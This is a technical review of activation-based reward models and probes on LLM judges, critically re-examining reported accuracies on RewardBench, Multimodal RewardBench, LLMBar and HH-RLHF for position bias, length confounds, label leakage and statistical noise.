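A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained beforehand, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to features that people can recognise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use published autoencoders to decide which directions a reward model should read. They run about 1,000 labelled pairs through the language model and count how often each dictionary entry is active for preferred and for rejected answers. They keep the 128 entries that lean most towards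 preferred answers and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. The inner products of the activation vector with these 256 directions go into a network with one hidden layer, which returns a score *s* for a single answer. Training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

so a pair stops affecting the weights once its scores are at least γ apart.

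With Gemma-2-9B-it, SparseRM ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly on PKU-SafeRLHF (a collection of safety preferences), 90.2% on a red-teaming set and 93.6% on TruthfulQA. Random directions scored only 1.4 to 2.9 points lower (93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%), and the full activation vector did as well as the selected sparse directions or slightly better. It is apparently easy to predict from this layer's activations whether an answer is safe or true, almost regardless of which directions are used. The case for the sparse directions therefore depends on answers unlike the training data, for which Liu and colleagues report better results than with the full vector.

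Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters contain enough information to grade an answer. Their system, INSPECTOR, gives the small model grading instructions and one solution to a mathematics or science problem. At each layer, it pools the activations over all tokens, for example by averaging, and compresses the result to 50 principal components. It adds summary statistics and fits a logistic regression. It then ranks the layers by accuracy and combines several of the best if that improves the result.

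The training sets typically had fewer than 100 examples for each grade from 1 to 5. The probes reached F1 scores (which account for both missed cases and false alarms) of 80–90% at separating high from low quality, and about 50–60% at predicting the exact grade. The grades came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, so these figures measure how well a small model can reproduce a large model's grades. If DeepSeek-V3 gives higher grades to a certain style of solution, an accurate probe will too.

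### The gap between activations and verdicts

Reading the activations helps only if they contain a signal that is missing from the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this in 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial pairs of LLMBar, where the worse answer is often the more polished one. The order-averaged verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the layer probe and 84.6% for the residual-stream probe. The judges' median accuracy on an easier set of LLMBar pairs was 89%, so the low agreement wasn't simply due to a lack of ability. If the test used all 319 pairs, five-fold cross-validation trained each probe on about 255 labels.

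The probe's accuracy of 0.846 substantially overstates how well it detects preference. A rule that always picks the shorter answer gets 0.799 of the adversarial pairs right, so a probe could do well just by detecting length. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They used regression to predict each of the probe's inputs from these features and kept only what was left over. Accuracy fell to 0.686, against 0.507 for the same procedure with shuffled labels, so about half of the probe's margin over chance remained. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict 0.482.

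These controls make it unlikely that the probe reads only length, but they don't show that it reads quality. A linear regression removes only linear traces of the nine features, and other cues may remain. It could also remove some genuine signal if better answers tend to be shorter. Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited activations inside 41 of the judges, but they say their results don't establish that the judge used the signal to reach its verdict.

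They ran the same comparison on eight benchmarks, with the 50 judges on each.

| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Order-averaged verdict | Layer probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
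| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The layer probe's headline gain averages 0.117 over a verdict from a single order. Order averaging, which needs no labels, accounts for about two fifths of that gain, and most of the rest comes from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On the other six benchmarks, the layer probe beats the order-averaged verdict by 1.5 percentage points on average and the residual-stream probe by 2.5. In a test with 256 labels each, LoRA fine-tuning gained more than the layer probe.

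Scores reported on the same benchmark are also not always comparable. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, SparseRM scored 94.4% and the residual-stream probe scored 64.7%. A difference that large probably comes from the choice of pairs or labels rather than from the probes.

### The surface-confound score

Mukherjee and Sitaram use what they call the surface-confound score to predict where a probe will help. The score is the accuracy, on held-out pairs, of a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels with answer length as its only input. A score of 0.5 means that length predicts which answer people preferred no better than chance.

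Across the eight benchmarks, the score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the layer probe's gain over the single-order verdict. Ranking the benchmarks by the gain over the order-averaged verdict gives the same order. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but a test over all 40,320 possible orderings gave *p* = 0.005, and dropping any one benchmark left the correlation between 0.86 and 0.96. The judges' average accuracy predicted the gain much less well, with a correlation of 0.21. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest fitting a probe when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise keeping the order-averaged verdict.

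Part of this correlation is desirable. A judge that favors long answers makes many mistakes on a benchmark where the short ones are better, and a probe can correct them. But on the same benchmark, the probe also learns from the labels to use length as a shortcut. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beats both probes. Its accuracy of 0.96 is surprising for a benchmark designed to be hard. The way Mukherjee and Sitaram turned sets of four answers into pairs may partly explain this.

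A probe that relies on shortcuts should fail when the data change, and theirs mostly did. Applying a probe fitted on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without refitting lowered accuracy by 0.29. A probe fitted on several datasets carried over to new ones, but gained only 0.03. Maiya and colleagues report that their probes generalise well to new domains, so the failure may be specific to some designs or benchmarks. Until that is clear, a developer should collect labels from the kind of answers the probe will judge.

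### Scoring one answer at a time

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no benefit from reading activations for single-answer scores, which best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning need. They used 80 graded answers from each of two collections of human rubric grades for answers in Indian languages. On Samiksha, with 50 judges, the correlation with the human grades was −0.006 for the judge's own score, −0.005 for the best layer and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, with 44 judges, the correlations were 0.013, 0.003 and −0.053. They had predicted no benefit because a prompt with only one answer involves no comparison that position or length could bias.

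The test only weakly supports that explanation. The judges' own scores were unrelated to the human grades, so a probe had no measurable skill to improve on. Perhaps nothing in this set-up could have tracked the grades. With 80 answers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.11, so the test could easily miss a modest effect for any one judge. Judges can also favour long answers when they see them one at a time, which would give a probe something to correct. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested 42 judges on two Indic benchmarks, probably the same ones. On subjective rubrics, the judges reached 58–66% of the agreement between humans, so judges' scores can be related to human grades on such material.

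*Beyond the Surface* (Lai et al., 2025) scores single answers with a method called LAGER. As Mukherjee and Sitaram describe it, LAGER combines the model's logits for the possible grades at every layer into one score, without changing the model's weights. This score correlated better with human ratings on three datasets than the usual output did. The middle-to-upper layers agreed with people better than the last layer did.

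Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile the two results by arguing that the benefit of reading a judge's internal layers depends on where its error arises. Reading them should help if the layers track quality but the judge's last step distorts the grade, whether through a bias for long answers or poorly calibrated grade probabilities. For example, a judge might give almost every answer a 4 while its middle layers still distinguish the good ones from the mediocre ones. This account is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by measuring calibration first and then predicting the gain on single answers.

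A newer method, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), also improves a frozen judge's ratings of single answers. It uses the judge's hidden states and original rating logits to predict a correction, then adds the correction to the activations at one layer. It therefore combines reading with steering. Because the correction depends on the answer, it can change the ranking even where the read-out is linear. Of the methods compared in the paper that leave the model frozen, it had the highest correlation with aggregate human scores. The benefit for single answers probably depends on the judge and the task, since two results were positive and a third, from judges with no measurable skill, found no benefit.

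### How a 95% accuracy became 65%

Probe accuracies are easy to inflate by accident. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdrew the main results of an earlier version. The study used pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin read the model's activations as it processed each conversation, without asking it for a verdict. The first version reported an accuracy of 95.2% for a small neural evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe, but these fell to 64.7% and 61.5% after correction.

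The 95.2% came from position bias. Kirin trained the evaluator on replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. A rerun of this test gave 94.9%, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first. Its score was the sum of a part that depended on the replies and a bonus for first place, like *d* and *b* in the order-averaging example. Randomising the order at test time would have given 57.1%, which is too low, because the bonus still overrides the content in many single runs. Averaging over both orders cancels the bonus and gives 64.7%. The first version's check for order effects found that the scores moved in opposite directions when the replies swapped places (a correlation of −0.94), but it missed the bonus because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

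The linear probe's 84.5% came from leakage between the training and test data. Kirin had turned each pair into two rows, the difference Δ between the replies' activations and its negative −Δ, and split the rows at random. A linear probe that fits *w* · Δ > 0 in training also gets *w* · (−Δ) < 0 right in the test. Splitting by row also gave a probe on single replies 21.75% accuracy, far below chance. The two replies in a pair share a conversation but have opposite labels, so when one was in the training set, the probe tended to give its label to the other.

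Kirin had read the 21.75% as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. A linear probe can't show this, because

$$w\cdot(h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}) = w\cdot h_{\text{preferred}} - w\cdot h_{\text{rejected}},$$

which is just the difference of two single-reply scores. In a fairer test with small nonlinear networks, one that scored each reply separately reached 64.9% and one that read both together reached 65.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points. For a reward model this is good news, since scoring answers one at a time seems to lose little.

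Another mistake had the opposite effect. In HH-RLHF the two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply, and the second version of the study cut long conversations off at the end. This made the two inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with, and the scoring rule counted all 649 as errors. The probe's accuracy came out at 56.5%, whereas the same measurement with the ends restored and ties counted as half right gives 60.6%. (The 61.5% comes from reading only the last of the four loops.)

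The corrected figures still beat simple rules such as picking the longer reply, which reach 52–53%. But the linear probe was trained on 32,000 labelled pairs, hundreds of times more than a few-shot method has. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, which used other models and a judging prompt, did even worse on HH-RLHF, at about 56%. HH-RLHF's labels are noisy, which limits any method, and Kirin tested only one family of small models. Even so, everyday human preference looks much harder to read from a frozen model than safety or truth.

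The same checks apply to the other probe studies. Maiya and colleagues split each dataset at random. Their text-quality pairs come from ratings of individual summaries and stories, so one text can appear in several pairs. If they split by pair rather than by text, the same text could be in both the training and test halves, which would favour a supervised probe over a prompted judge. This overlap could not explain the success of their unsupervised probes, which are trained without labels.

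## Accuracy on standard benchmarks and the number of labels

The Activation RM's published accuracies all come from one group, so they are worth checking in ways similar to those that exposed the errors in Kirin's probe results. Chai and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, which contains only text, and on Multimodal RewardBench, which adds images. On both, it had higher overall accuracy than any other method they tried on the same frozen model. The results for individual sections are much less uniform.

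### Results on RewardBench

Chai and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, two models with about seven billion parameters that accept both images and text. They also ran fewer tests on Granite Vision 3.1, which has two billion parameters. They used the first 130 pairs in each section of a benchmark as labelled examples and tested on the rest. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, gives the size of each section. Subtracting 130 from each leaves 610 test pairs for safety, 228 for chat, 326 for harder chat and 1,301 for reasoning, or 2,465 in all.

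The zero-shot judge in these experiments is the model with a plain judging prompt and no examples. The voting method has the model write three evaluations and takes the majority verdict. Sparse attention vectors use the same labelled examples as steering, but read the attention heads instead of overwriting them. Under the published RewardBench prompt, the model picks the better answer based on correctness, helpfulness, depth, safety and compliance with the request. The prompt is worded the same way in every section, so only the labelled examples indicate which of these matters most in a given section.

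| Model and method | Safety | Chat | Harder chat | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | | | | | |
| Zero-shot judge | 75.9 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 71.97 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 80.0 | 87.7 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 74.56 |
| Vote of three | 77.0 | 89.9 | 57.7 | 69.2 | 71.52 |
| Token probability, unsteered | 50.0 | 46.1 | 52.5 | 50.2 | 50.06 |
| Sparse attention vectors | 76.5 | 90.2 | 56.8 | 74.3 | 74.50 |
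| Activation RM | 78.0 | 94.7 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 77.24 |
| **LLaVA-OneVision-7B** | | | | | |
| Zero-shot judge | 68.9 | 82.9 | 40.5 | 52.8 | 57.93 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 58.7 | 43.4 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 50.71 |
| Vote of three | 67.2 | 84.2 | 40.8 | 52.7 | 57.65 |
| Token probability, unsteered | 49.5 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 47.4 | 49.09 |
| Sparse attention vectors | 69.4 | 85.7 | 45.6 | 65.2 | 64.50 |
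| Activation RM | 71.0 | 88.6 | 50.3 | 69.0 | 68.84 |
| **Granite Vision 3.1 (2B)** | | | | | |
| Zero-shot judge | 52.1 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 49.0 | 55.3 | 52.8 | 48.9 | 50.02 |
| Token probability, unsteered | 60.3 | 54.8 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 53.59 |
| Activation RM | 69.8 | 69.7 | 47.2 | 53.4 | 58.17 |

An accuracy *p* measured on *n* pairs has a standard error of

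$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the steered Qwen model, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points on safety, 1.5 on chat, 2.7 on harder chat, 1.1 on reasoning and 0.8 overall. Its lead of 5.3 points over the zero-shot judge is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. Its lead over eight examples in the prompt is 2.7 points, or a little over two standard errors, but the steered model had many more labels in that comparison. These calculations treat the two accuracies as independent, but both methods judged the same pairs, which usually makes the true error of the difference smaller. However, the head search is random, and the standard errors don't include variation between searches.

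Most of the gain for Qwen and LLaVA came from reasoning. Qwen judged 130 more pairs correctly with steering than as a zero-shot judge. It gained 107 in reasoning and 28 in chat and safety combined, and lost 5 in harder chat. For LLaVA, 211 of the 269 additional correct pairs were in reasoning. This is partly because reasoning makes up more than half of the test pairs, but both models' accuracy also rose by more points in reasoning than in any other section. Granite's reasoning accuracy hardly changed, but it improved by 18 points on safety and 19 on chat, from a zero-shot judge that was close to guessing.

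Sparse attention vectors, which read the attention heads, achieved about half of the steered model's gain over the zero-shot judge with Qwen and about 60% with LLaVA. Steering scored 2.7 points higher than this method with Qwen and 4.3 points higher with LLaVA. Because both methods drew on the same pool of labels, this comparison is a fairer test of steering than the one with the eight-example prompt.

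On the text benchmark, steering closed about a third of the gap between Qwen's score and GPT-4o's 87.6%, though Chai and colleagues write that their method "closes the gap".

### Better judgement or less position bias

Qwen got 50.1% with unsteered token-probability scoring and 72.0% as a zero-shot judge. This gap is odd. A model normally writes "A" because "A" is its most probable next token, so comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" after the same prompt should give nearly the same verdicts. Presumably the two methods used different prompts, or the scoring program looked up tokens other than the ones the model tends to write. The 27-point rise from unsteered to steered token scoring is therefore a poor measure of what steering adds, and the zero-shot judge is a better baseline.

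Some evidence suggests that the unsteered scores mostly reflect a preference for one letter. On the safety section of Multimodal RewardBench, both models scored 49.21% (186 of 378 pairs) with unsteered token scoring. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the answers once, when they built the benchmark, so any two judges that always choose the same letter as each other get identical scores. Two judges guessing at random would get identical scores only about 3% of the time. This is one match in a large table, so it's suggestive at most.

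A judge with a strong letter preference can look useless even if it distinguishes good answers from bad ones quite well. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the better answer, leaving position aside, vary from pair to pair with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and follow a normal distribution. Let *b* be the bonus for one of the two letters. If the better answer has that letter half the time, accuracy is

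$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+b}{s}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-b}{s}\right)\right],$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *m* = 0.745 and *s* = 1, a judge without a letter bonus gets 77% of pairs right, which is the accuracy of the steered Qwen model. A bonus of 3 lowers this to 51%, about what Qwen scored without steering. A bonus of 0.72 lowers it to 72%, the accuracy of the zero-shot judge. A moderate position bias in the zero-shot judge could thus account for the entire gain on RewardBench.

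An order-averaged baseline would settle this with little extra work, but Chai and colleagues don't report one for any unsteered method. They randomised the order of the answers, so a position bias wouldn't favour the better answer on average, but it could still cause errors. For the probes that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested, order averaging accounted for about two fifths of the main reported gain. If the same share applied here, the steered Qwen model would lead an order-averaged judge by about three points.

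Position bias alone can't explain LLaVA's zero-shot accuracy of 40.5% on harder chat, because with random order it pulls accuracy towards 50% and never below it. LLaVA usually preferred the worse answer, as judges often do on the LLMBar pairs in this section, where the worse answer may be more polished. Steering raised its accuracy to 50.3%, which is chance. Steering may have stopped the model from favouring polished answers but left it unable to judge these pairs. However, a stronger preference for one letter would also move accuracy from 40% towards 50%, so the rise isn't clear evidence of improvement. On the same section, steering lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with Qwen and 5.8 with Granite.

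Writing out an explanation before the verdict didn't make these models more accurate. Qwen scored 70.2% on RewardBench when it reasoned step by step first and 70.7% with a vote over several such attempts, both slightly below the plain judge. Chai and colleagues also tried steering after the model had written out its reasoning, and found little effect.

With eight examples in the prompt, LLaVA's accuracy on chat fell from 82.9% to 43.4%, while Qwen's barely changed. A score below chance on easy pairs suggests that LLaVA couldn't use the examples. It may have failed to identify which answers to judge, or given verdicts in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Steering avoids both problems because the prompt stays short and the program reads probabilities instead of written verdicts. This is a practical advantage for a small model, but it comes from handling the task format and doesn't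 require the activations to carry any new information about quality.

### One category behind the multimodal average

Chai and colleagues divide Multimodal RewardBench into seven categories because they count mathematics and coding separately. They removed 130 pairs from each category, which left 3,801 for testing. The table compares the zero-shot judge with the Activation RM and gives two sets of figures for GPT-4o, one from Chai and colleagues and one from the benchmark's creators.

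| Category | Test pairs | LLaVA, zero-shot | LLaVA, steered | Qwen, zero-shot | Qwen, steered | GPT-4o (Chai and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Yasunaga and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 493 | 53.5 | 49.9 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| Preference | 524 | 51.8 | 48.6 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 48.1 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge | 500 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | 384 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 67.6 |
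| Coding | 452 | 57.9 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 60.2 | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| Safety | 378 | 4.9 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 98.1 | 85.2 | 74.8 |
| Visual questions | 1,070 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 47.5 | 87.2 |
| Mean of the seven | | 46.6 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 57.9 | 70.8 |
| Mean without safety | | 53.6 | 51.0 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 53.4 | 70.1 |

LLaVA's average rises by nearly nine points with steering, entirely because of the safety category. Its accuracy falls in all six other categories. Without safety, the steered model averages 51.0%, compared with 53.6% for the zero-shot judge, 54.5% with eight examples in the prompt and 53.9% for sparse attention vectors. Only unsteered token scoring does worse, at 49.9%. Qwen's average without safety rises by half a point. Its accuracy rises by two to three points each in mathematics and coding, about two in visual questions and about one in preference, but falls by two to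 three points each in correctness and knowledge. None of these changes is larger than about one standard error.

Yasunaga and colleagues built the safety category from PAIRS, a set of questions that test for social bias, and Hateful Memes, a collection of offensive images. The licence for Hateful Memes is restrictive, so they left it out of the public release. That leaves the 508 pairs from PAIRS, or 378 after removing 130. Most of Chai and colleagues' percentages in this category correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 378. A typical PAIRS question shows a photograph of a person and asks whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is always "unclear", because the person's appearance isn't enough to tell.

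A judge with labelled examples from PAIRS can therefore score 100% by learning to always choose "unclear", without using the photograph or identifying why the other answer is biased. Sparse attention vectors reached exactly 100% with Qwen. The zero-shot judge has no examples showing that the same answer is always right, so the comparison measures knowledge of the test as well as skill at judging.

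LLaVA-OneVision's zero-shot accuracy is 4.9%. Unless many of its verdicts were unreadable and counted as errors, the model distinguished the two kinds of answer almost perfectly but preferred the wrong one. Other open models also score far below chance on these questions. Yasunaga and colleagues report 20.1% for Llava-1.5-13B and 20.9% for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. If LLaVA-OneVision's verdicts were all readable, reversing them all would give 95.1%, above the steered model's 81.6%. A developer could learn from a handful of labels that the verdicts need reversing.

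This result is still the best evidence that steering can do more than remove a letter preference. Position bias can't produce an accuracy of 4.9% when the answers are in random order, and adding a constant to the log-odds of the two letters couldn't raise that to 81.6%. Overwriting the heads must have changed how LLaVA responded to the content of the answers.

### GPT-4o's score

Chai and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 55.4% for GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench, which would put it well behind the steered Qwen model at 69.3%. Yasunaga and colleagues measured 71.5%, a total that includes Hateful Memes, where GPT-4o did poorly. Weighting their category results by the number of test pairs that Chai and colleagues used gives about 73%, so GPT-4o should be about four points ahead of the steered Qwen model. Yasunaga and colleagues also scored the 130 pairs per category that Chai and colleagues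 kept for labels, but removing those pairs can't account for the gap between 55.4% and 73%.

The largest discrepancy is in visual questions, where GPT-4o scored 47.5% in Chai and colleagues' test and 87.2% in the other. These questions have short answers and depend on the picture, so GPT-4o's accuracy would be close to chance if it had not received the images. Its accuracy on knowledge and mathematics would fall less, because some of those questions can be partly worked out from the text. On PAIRS, "unclear" would be an even more natural choice without the photograph, which might be why GPT-4o did better there in Chai and colleagues' test (85.2% against 74.8%). Missing images would fit this pattern well, though nothing Chai and colleagues published confirms that they were missing. An error in reading GPT-4o's verdicts could also explain the low scores, but it would less easily explain the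 higher score on PAIRS.

A table in *BaseReward* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 70.8%, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the category figures are identical to those Yasunaga and colleagues published and 70.8% is their mean. The same table lists *R1-Reward* (2025), a reward model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 82.2%, compared with a mean of 68.6% for the steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Do narrow criteria suit the method?

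Chai and colleagues attribute the safety results to what they call "taskness". They think a few examples can convey a well-defined criterion such as safety, but a few mathematics problems give little information about the next one, which may come from a different branch of mathematics. They expect few-shot reward models, including the Activation RM, to work best when the criterion is narrow.

The explanation is plausible because a single average for all inputs can represent a rule that doesn't change between them. PAIRS is about as narrow as a criterion can be, so the large gains there with both models fit this explanation.

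The RewardBench results for the two larger models go against the claim. Safety accuracy rose by 2.1 points with each of them, while accuracy on reasoning, which Chai and colleagues give as an example of a broad domain, rose by 8.2 and 16.2 points. With Qwen, putting eight examples in the prompt gave higher safety accuracy than steering. The Granite results partly support the claim, since safety accuracy rose a lot and reasoning accuracy very little, but the largest gain was in chat, which they also call broad.

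RewardBench's safety section may not be narrow. According to Lambert and colleagues, the better answer is a refusal in 490 of its 740 pairs. In the other 250, the better answer complies with a harmless request that contains an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A judge that learns from the examples to reward refusals will get those 250 pairs wrong. If so, "safety" in RewardBench is harder to convey in a few examples than its name suggests, and the small gain is consistent with the explanation.

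The reasoning result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Lambert and colleagues assembled the reasoning section from one set of 447 mathematics problems and six sets of 164 programs, one set per programming language. If the data file keeps each set together, the first 130 pairs all belong to a single set, because every set has more than 130 pairs. At least three quarters of the test pairs then come from sets that supplied no labels. For example, the labels might all have come from mathematics problems while most of the test consisted of code. An average that encoded the details of one kind of problem should not help much with the others, whereas a general correction to the judging, such as removing a letter preference, would help with all of them.

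The order of the file could also affect the results on harder chat. If the file follows the order in which Lambert and colleagues list the sets, the 130 labels include no adversarial LLMBar pairs, while 319 of the 326 test pairs are adversarial. The poor results would then come from the lack of adversarial examples among the labels, and a developer with better-chosen examples might do much better.

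Publishing the accuracy for each set separately would resolve most of this. The benchmark also allows a direct test of the claim, using 130 labels from one programming language and comparing the gain on the remaining pairs in that language with the gain on the other five languages and on mathematics. If the method captures narrow criteria, the gain should shrink as the test pairs become less similar to the labeled ones.

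### From 12 labels to 130

Chai and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment on RewardBench with fewer examples. The label counts are probably per section, as in the main experiment, so 12 labels would mean 48 over the whole benchmark.

| Labels | Safety | Chat | Harder chat | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 74.3 | 93.9 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 76.06 |
| 20 | 77.0 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 78.4 | 76.67 |
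| 40 | 75.6 | 93.0 | 60.4 | 77.1 | 75.98 |
| 80 | 76.4 | 93.0 | 57.1 | 79.2 | 76.88 |
| 130 | 78.0 | 94.7 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 77.24 |
| Typical standard error | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.85 |

Chai and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more examples, but the evidence for this is weak. Overall accuracy rises by 1.2 points from 12 labels to 130, or 29 pairs out of 2,465, and is slightly lower with 40 labels than with 12. A straight line fitted to the five overall accuracies against the logarithm of the number of labels rises by about 0.3 points per doubling, but with *p* ≈ 0.16 the slope could easily be chance. The uncertainty in the 1.2-point rise depends on how often the 12-label and 130-label versions of the reward model disagree about the same pair, which Chai and colleagues don't report. If they disagreed on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of the rise would be about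 0.6 points, and the rise would be just under two standard errors. If they disagreed on a fifth, it would be 1.3 standard errors.

The more useful finding is that the first 12 labels give 101 of the 130 additional correct verdicts that the full set gives over the zero-shot judge. Accuracy improves little after that. This helps someone with little data, but it is also the pattern to expect if steering mainly fixes a simple fault that is the same in every pair. A dozen examples might be enough to find which heads produce a preference for "A", whereas learning to recognise good answers should keep benefiting from more examples.

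The row for 12 labels may have used more than 12. The averages and the head search both need labels, and Chai and colleagues say that not every example in the pool goes into every steering vector. If they varied only the number of examples in the averages and let the search use all 130 throughout, the flat line would show only that the averages need few examples. The search seems to need more labels than the averages do. A set of heads with a true accuracy of 75% has a 3% chance of judging all 12 pairs correctly, and one with 85% has a 14% chance. Because the search tries 32 sets of heads for every example, some of the weaker ones will look perfect by luck. The search does get more information from each pair than whether the verdict was right, since its reward is the log-probability of the right verdict, but 12 examples would still be very few for choosing among several hundred heads.

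Chai and colleagues also varied the number of solved examples in each prompt used to compute the averages. LLaVA's overall accuracy on RewardBench was 68.8% with two examples per prompt, 64.9% with four and 65.0% with eight. These figures contradict the paper's description of a general improvement with more examples, especially for LLaVA. Nearly all the loss was in reasoning, where accuracy dropped from 69.0% to 60.5% between two and four examples. Reasoning had contributed most to LLaVA's result, and the drop halved its gain there over the zero-shot judge. The main results use the best of the three settings, and if Chai and colleagues chose it after seeing the test accuracies, those results are somewhat too high.

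Qwen's row for eight examples per prompt matches LLaVA's row for four to the second decimal in all six columns, which must be a copying error. Qwen's other results are 75.8%, 75.5% and 75.5% for two, four and twelve examples, so the number of examples made no visible difference. These runs seem to have used 80 labels, but the two-example result is 1.1 points below the 76.9% for 80 labels in the other experiment. The number of examples per prompt may not have been the same in both. Still, the gap between these two runs with the same pool of labels is almost as large as the entire rise from 12 labels to 130, which is another reason not to read a trend into that rise. Repeating the experiment several times for each number of labels, with freshly drawn labels and a new head search each time, would show how much of the variation is noise.

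### Mistakes in the labels

The abstract of the 2026 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* adds the claim that the method remains "robust to noisy exemplars", but doesn't report how many of the examples were wrong or how much accuracy fell.

For mistakes that occur at random, the claim is believable. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, and a choice of heads gives the truly better answer a probability *q* in every pair. Its average reward in the head search is then

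$$(1-\varepsilon)\log q + \varepsilon\log(1-q).$$

With correct labels, heads that give *q* = 0.8 get a reward of −0.22, and heads that can't distinguish the answers get −0.69. If one label in five is wrong, the better heads get −0.50 and the others still get −0.69. The gap shrinks from 0.47 to 0.19, but the better heads still have the higher reward. The noise also moves the maximum reward to *q* = 1 − ε, or 0.8, so the search favours less confident predictions. This wouldn't change accuracy on pairs by itself, but it would affect anyone who uses the probabilities as scores.

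Random mistakes therefore act much like a smaller set of labels. In a simple average of the difference between preferred and rejected answers, a fraction ε of flipped labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε and leaves the sampling noise roughly as it was. On that basis, *n* noisy labels are worth about

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,n$$

correct ones. With 20% of them wrong, 130 labels are worth about 47, and with 30% wrong, about 21. Qwen did nearly as well with 20 or 40 labels as with 130, so if those runs really used so few, random mistakes at these rates should cost it only a point or so.

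The formula reaches zero when half the labels are wrong, since they then carry no information about which answer is better. Running the method with labels assigned by coin flip would therefore test whether its gain comes from the labelled preferences. If the steered model still beat the zero-shot judge, the gain would have to come from something else, and robustness to noise would suggest that the labels hardly matter.

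Mistakes that annotators share are more serious because they don't cancel out. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer regardless of quality, the averages and the head search will both include length in the criterion, and collecting more labels from the same people will reinforce this bias.

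## Tests against length, format, tone and self-preference bias

Reward models commonly learn a bias toward long answers from annotators, along with several other biases. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that correlate with human choices in training data, so a reward model can fit the labels by detecting them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same overfitting to length and tone in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with preferences for the style of particular language models and for answers in a particular position.

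### Why small biases grow

A bias lowers a reward model's benchmark accuracy somewhat, but it does more damage when a system selects answers by their score, because the selected answers tend to have more of whatever raises the score. Suppose the score is *q* + 0.5ℓ, where *q* is quality and ℓ is length, both in standard deviations and unrelated to each other. This reward model ranks 85% of random pairs correctly. If a system keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers, that answer is on average 1.58 standard deviations better than a typical answer and 0.79 standard deviations longer, although the extra length adds no quality. With an unbiased score, it would be 1.77 standard deviations better. Training on the score can increase length further, since the language model can learn to write longer answers than any in the original sample.

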